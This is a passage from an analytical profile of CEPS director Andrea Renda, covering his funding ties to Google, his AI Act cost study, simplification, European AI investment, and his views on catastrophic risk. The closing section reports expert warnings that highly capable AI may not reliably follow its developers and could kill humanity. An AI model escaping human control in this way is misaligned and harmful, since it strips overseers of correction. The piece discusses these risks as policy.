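The Flemish government's innovation agency, Agentschap Innoveren & Ondernemen, lists Renda as vice-chair of ESIR for 2026–27 on its page *Expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation*. But the page gives the group 16 members and calls 2026–27 its third term, whereas EU Reporter gives it 21 members and counts 2024–25 as the third. The agency has probably updated an old text and may have carried his name over. EU Reporter names only the chair, Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen.

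AGCOM set up its committee for two years, with the option of renewal. AGCOM's *Istituzione di un tavolo tecnico per la garanzia del pluralismo* (2026), which set up a separate forum on AI, copyright and media pluralism in May 2026, still cites the committee's founding decision but does not renew the committee. Renda's STOA post is also doubtful, because the OECD speaker page leaves it out of a long list of his posts.

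### Independence and funding

The Commission is a client of CEPS, and Renda also regularly advises it without pay. He sat on the group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, and two years later the Commission paid for the study he led on what similar requirements would cost. Someone in that position might keep the estimate low, to please a client or because he believed in the requirements.

The study's 10 per cent assumption kept the total down, but its figures for quality management systems helped the AI Act's opponents. Renda has also kept criticising the Commission while advising it. In the 2026 report for AGCOM, he objects that the Commission proposed to simplify the Act without a genuine impact assessment.

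The published criticism is mostly about Google. According to Campaign for Accountability, Google became a corporate member of CEPS in 2014, while the Commission was investigating it for favouring its own services in search results. Neither Google nor CEPS had disclosed how much Google paid. In January 2015 Renda spoke at a European Parliament event on internet monopolies and began by asking, "What Internet monopolies?" That April he published a paper against "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should not favour its own products. Google's rivals were relying on this principle in their complaints. In September he urged the Commission not to give its case a meaning unrelated to antitrust. None of his papers mentioned that Google helped to fund CEPS.

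This criticism is strongest on the lack of disclosure. Readers of a paper on the Google case would want to know that Google was paying the author's employer, however good its argument. Campaign for Accountability has much less evidence that the money changed what Renda wrote. It relies on the timing and on the similarity between his arguments and Google's, but an economist could have reached the same conclusions without the funding. The group also acknowledges that CEPS had many other corporate supporters.

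Google's link with the College of Europe was more direct. The College's rector and Google's Brussels lobbyist signed the agreement for the Google Chair in Digital Innovation in November 2016. The College's *New - Google Chair in Digital Innovation* said the chair was set up "with the financial support of Google", but gave no amount. In return, the College offered the new course, a lecture series and an annual conference. Renda was the first holder and served for three years, after which the chair ceased to exist.

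Campaign for Accountability writes that Google chose Renda. The College announced his appointment without saying who had made it. This matters because a sponsor that picks the professor has far more influence than one that only pays. The 2015 papers came before the chair, so the chair can't explain them. If Google did have a say, though, the papers could help explain its choice.

The group's Tech Transparency Project then criticised his inaugural lecture, in *Google Chair's Inaugural Lecture Discusses a Google Priority* (April 2018). Renda had discussed whether the developers of self-driving cars should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even when not at fault. The Project accused him of siding with Google by doubting that they should be. The passage it quotes is weak evidence of bias, because Renda describes both the objection that strict liability discourages investment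 and the reply that victims need someone who can pay, then adds that "we don't have answers for this".

The Project also counts at least four Google-funded papers, on subjects such as antitrust and copyright, that Renda wrote or co-wrote. If the count is right, those papers are a closer financial tie than his employer's membership fees. Campaign for Accountability quotes a Berlin institute defending its own Google funding, but neither document includes a reply from Renda or CEPS.

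Some of his later work goes against Google's interests. In 2022 he and Alex Engler argued that the AI Act put too much responsibility on companies that build products on other firms' AI models, and too little on the developers of those models, such as Google. He had left the chair two years earlier, so the paper is weak evidence of how free he felt while he held it.

The OECD speaker page also lists him as a non-executive board member of Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. Companies House, the British company register, lists Neil French as the only current director of Canonical Group Limited, the group's main UK-registered company, and does not list Renda among its past or present officers. He could hold the seat at another company in the group. A software company has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Under the OECD's rules, members of its expert groups should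 avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If one arises, they must report it to the OECD's staff and the co-chairs at once, and can withdraw from the discussion or send a replacement.

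## Director of Research since 2023, and what he argues about AI policy

CEPS announced on 14 September 2023 that its board had appointed Renda Director of Research for three years from 1 November. He succeeded Cinzia Alcidi, who works on economic policy and jobs, and Steven Blockmans, a specialist in foreign policy and institutions. They had shared the post since autumn 2020, when Daniel Gros retired after twenty years as director, according to CEPS (2020).

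The Director of Research leads CEPS's research agenda and is responsible for the quality of its methods and publications. Renda said he wanted more partners around the world, better use of the talent CEPS already had, and research that crossed disciplines and had an impact.

His term ran until the end of October 2026, and CEPS does not appear to have announced a renewal or a successor. The latest dated evidence of him in the post is Euronews' *AI isn't a threat if kept 'under control and public', expert says* (2026), a video from 10 September.

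### The research programme

CEPS produced nearly 200 publications in 2025, on subjects from capital markets to migration. According to its annual report for that year, just over 40 per cent of its net income came from the EU institutions, about the same share as in 2023. Projects funded by foundations, which CEPS had worked to increase, brought in 16 per cent, and membership fees brought in 14 per cent.

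Renda's own interests are clearest in GRID, which he still leads. It has grown so large that CEPS has divided it into four teams. The table draws on CEPS's *Research Priorities 2026-27* (2026), for which Renda wrote the foreword.

| Team | Subjects | Some of the work planned for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ | AI and related topics | A task force on AI in priority industries; a roadmap for AI in public services |
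| TIPIC | Technology policy, diplomacy and governance | The EU's digital strategy abroad; training for Ukrainian officials |
| BRIEF | Better regulation, industrial economics and foresight | Ways to make rules under uncertainty; principles for industrial policy |
| HAGRID | Health, agriculture, research, innovation and development | Pandemic preparedness; the EU's research programme after 2028 |

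BRIEF continues the work of his thesis. In 2025 Renda gave the Commission's research department a lecture on what he calls "quantum policymaking", which combines foresight, rules that adapt over time, and judging a policy by several criteria at once, the last of which he had recommended in 2011. CEPS reports that the Commission's industry department, which he had advised in 2023, mentioned this work in its blueprint for industrial policy at the end of 2025, though that doesn't mean officials now assess rules this way.

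Renda is also principal investigator of AI World, according to the project's website. The online platform turns data on technologies, industries and regions into interactive charts for governments, investors and companies. Its director is Pierre-Alexandre Balland, the chief data scientist at CEPS (Rossi 2026, in *CEPS Ideas Lab*). Balland's field, complexity economics, starts from what a region already does well and looks for related activities it could move into. CEPS uses this method to advise governments on where public investment would achieve most. In 2025, Renda and Balland presented a study of Sweden's competitiveness in Stockholm, partly in closed meetings with policymakers.

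The institute's main annual event is the Ideas Lab. In his introduction to the report on the 2026 edition, held on 2 and 3 March, Renda wrote that almost 900 people came, far more than in earlier years (CEPS, 2026). Balland chaired a panel on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the report's summary of the AI sessions, the technology is ready but most organisations are not, because they add agents to their existing routines instead of redesigning the work. Another session covered Europe's difficulty in turning research into products. The EU leads the world in research output but holds only about 10 per cent of AI patents, against 30 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Because the report summarises what many speakers said, it shows which subjects CEPS chose rather than what Renda thinks.

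### The AI Act and its influence abroad

Renda gave a broad account of his views in August 2025 in *Europe's AI moment*, an interview with the Spanish think tank Funcas. He warned against expecting too much too soon from the AI Act, which he called "a very difficult piece of legislation". It took six to seven years to prepare, and AI changed so much in that time that lawmakers had to rewrite entire sections. They added general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only after an intense debate. He said other countries would find such a law hard to copy, and that many of them were giving up on regulating AI.

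EU rules can still spread without being copied, through what is known as the Brussels Effect: companies that adapt to the rules for the European market often find it easier to apply them everywhere. Renda said its best hope was Donald Trump, because American deregulation was leading many companies and investors to see Europe as the more stable place to develop AI, but he gave no figures for this. His argument also depends on Europe having something to offer those investors, which he said the AI Act could not provide. In his view, the law helps build trust, but excellence also requires investment, infrastructure, data, cloud services and skills.

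He denies that regulation holds back innovation, at least "when it's properly written", and says that large and small technology companies want better rules, not fewer. The qualification makes his claim hard to disprove, because he could call any rule that harms innovation badly written. His critics think the AI Act is such a rule. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Renda's own cost study gives this criticism some support, since several companies told his team that they might avoid high-risk AI altogether.

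### Simplifying the rules

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Renda welcomes simplification if officials do it carefully. In his foreword to the research priorities, he promises that CEPS will push for simplification "for long-term wellbeing, not short-term regulatory relief". He objected that the Commission had not carried out a genuine impact assessment of the changes, and he was making similar complaints in 2006.

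Renda does not defend the current rulebook as it stands. According to *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world*, a CEPS task force counts 88 EU laws related to digitalisation, up from roughly 20 a dozen years earlier. Their average length has doubled in two decades, and the task force is concerned that they overlap and contradict each other. CEPS also plans to propose an AI system that would help officials work with existing EU law and draft new legislation.

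Industry had a good argument for acting quickly. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) pointed out in February that the technical standards would not be ready in time, that official guidance was still missing and that several countries had not yet set up their enforcement authorities. A company cannot realistically comply under those conditions. The high-risk duties were due to apply from that August, and a full assessment of the postponement might not have been finished by then. Renda's objection is more persuasive for the other amendments, which were less urgent.

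It also has independent support. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel found that the Commission's proposals for simplifying its digital rules would introduce new inconsistencies, which a proper comparison of options is meant to catch. But Bruegel also wanted much more far-reaching reform. The Verfassungsblog article, written after the Parliament had adopted the amendments, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained time. It is still unclear whether the duties themselves are too heavy, and Renda's 2021 cost study can't settle that question.

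### Where Europe should build, and how much

Renda thinks Europe should invest where countries have real capabilities, not wherever a government would like to host a project. He makes this case in *We cannot build Europe's digital future on national preferences*, an article by the Danish IT industry association IT-Branchen announcing him as a keynote speaker. His example is the EU's AI factories, which give companies, especially small ones, access to supercomputers for developing and testing AI. He considers the factories necessary but badly placed, because their locations don't match the leading AI hubs or the places with the most specialists, and aren't always where energy is competitively priced. CEPS's *United Europe of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had similarly recommended investing more in existing hubs and connecting them better.

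This is slightly at odds with his thesis, in which he criticised officials for adding up gains without asking who receives them. Building in the strongest regions may produce the largest total gain, but the jobs and expertise then go to places that are already ahead. Governments that help pay for the programme have an understandable reason to want a share. Companies in a region without an AI factory can still use a supercomputer remotely, but the region would miss out on the specialists who work at the factory.

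A larger disagreement is about whether Europe should try to develop leading AI models at all. Renda told Funcas that complete technological independence is unachievable and that Europe should concentrate on its critical dependencies. By his figures, American companies supply over 80 per cent of Europe's cloud services and around 95 per cent of the AI models Europeans use. "That wouldn't be a problem if the U.S. remained a friendly ally," he said, citing Elon Musk's comments about possibly switching off the Starlink satellite service in Europe. In 2023 he was directing an EU-funded project to support the working groups of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, but by 2026 he was writing that the EU could no longer assume Washington would be on its side.

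Renda wants one large European initiative for trustworthy AI in government, industry and science. In a CEPS paper, he combines two existing proposals: an "AI moonshot" from a European association of AI laboratories and a public fund for digital infrastructure. He told Funcas that the Commission had taken up the idea in its Competitiveness Compass, the economic strategy it published in 2025.

Bruegel argued the opposite in *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026). Its case has two parts:

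- **Rules matter more than nationality.** A European company can also build a biased model or act against European standards. Enforcing the law evenly on everyone is therefore a better protection than favouring domestic companies.
- **A lead in AI does not last.** Computing becomes more efficient very quickly, and developers can't stop others from imitating their models. Bruegel cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly built its success in early 2025 on OpenAI's work. Europe would gain more by adapting the best available models to its factories and businesses.

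The point about rules does not address Renda's worry about the United States. The EU can fine an American company that breaks its law, but it cannot easily force one to keep serving European customers if Washington orders it to stop. Bruegel partly allows for this by proposing to pay for enough computing and cloud capacity to keep the European economy running during a disruption, and by favouring open-source models, which users can run on their own machines. Renda wants much of the new investment to go into using AI in industry and public services. The question left between them is mostly how much capacity to hold in reserve, and neither gives a figure.

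Bruegel's argument about imitation is stronger, because it suggests that money spent catching up with the leaders would soon lose its value. But imitation requires capacity, and DeepSeek could do it because it already had capable engineers and enough computing power, which is close to what Renda wants Europe to build. *The AI Storm*, a November 2026 policy brief from CSDS, a research centre at the Free University of Brussels, takes a middle position. It recommends giving priority to Europe's industrial strengths while continuing to invest at every level of the technology, to reduce dependence on others.

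### A "digital social contract"

Renda also thinks legislation alone is not enough. He told Funcas that Europe needs "a renewed digital social contract", with more accountable companies, smarter governments, a stronger civil society and citizens who understand digital technology better. Civil society groups would get tools to examine algorithms, and regulators would use AI to supervise companies. In 2025 he spoke at a UNESCO meeting about creating a network of national AI supervisors.

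He ranked disinformation first among the expected harms that motivate his views, citing Musk's promotion of German parties that want to dismantle the EU. He also fears that companies will use AI for the tasks they now give to beginners and later have too few experienced workers. In his 2026 foreword, he predicted that AI's effect on jobs would become visible in official statistics that year.

He is also concerned about what economists call "so-so automation", which he describes as automation that lowers quality along with costs. His examples are chatbots that replace customer service staff and courts that decide a case in five minutes instead of five years. The court example is less clear than he suggests, because a five-year wait also serves people badly, and a fast decision with a right of appeal to a human judge might be an improvement.

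The proposal's weakness is that a contract needs parties who accept obligations, and Renda mostly lists qualities that everyone should have. He does not say who would pay for the tools that civil society groups need, or what would happen to a company that refused them access. Bruegel is slightly more concrete on jobs. It wants the EU to use regulation and financial support to reward companies whose AI complements their workers instead of replacing them.

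### Catastrophic risk

In the Funcas interview, Renda complained that less than 1 per cent of venture capital in AI had gone into sectors like energy, while most of it was "chasing speculative AGI" or military uses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses the term for systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful mental work, and says they could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. If that is right, "speculative" is a poor description, and Europe needs to prepare for AGI whether or not investors are neglecting energy.

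He addressed the danger more directly a year later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies "are gambling with our lives" (Hajdari, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

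Asked about this estimate, which Euronews attributed to a former Anthropic researcher, Renda said it was "not the first time" people had built something that could kill everyone, and that "stupid technology" could also do so in many ways. He said the main problem was that outsiders don't know enough about what happens inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He called for much more auditing of these companies and more money for public research. He also said it was "very stupid" to give AI powers that people cannot control.

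Renda did not dismiss such warnings as marketing by AI companies, as Semafor has noted some Europeans do. His comparison with earlier dangers is only mildly reassuring, though, because governments put nuclear weapons under strict state control and negotiated treaties and inspections. The audits he is asking for resemble those inspections, but they would mainly show how large the danger is, and he did not say what should happen if the auditors found that Hubinger was right. By then, some members of the US Congress were trying to ban superintelligent AI outright.

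Renda also treats control as a choice that developers make when they design a system. Hubinger warns that developers may not have that choice, because nobody yet knows how to make a system far more capable than people reliably do what its developers want. If so, Renda's advice not to give AI uncontrollable powers would mean not building such systems until somebody knows how to control them, a much more drastic policy than auditing the companies trying to build them.
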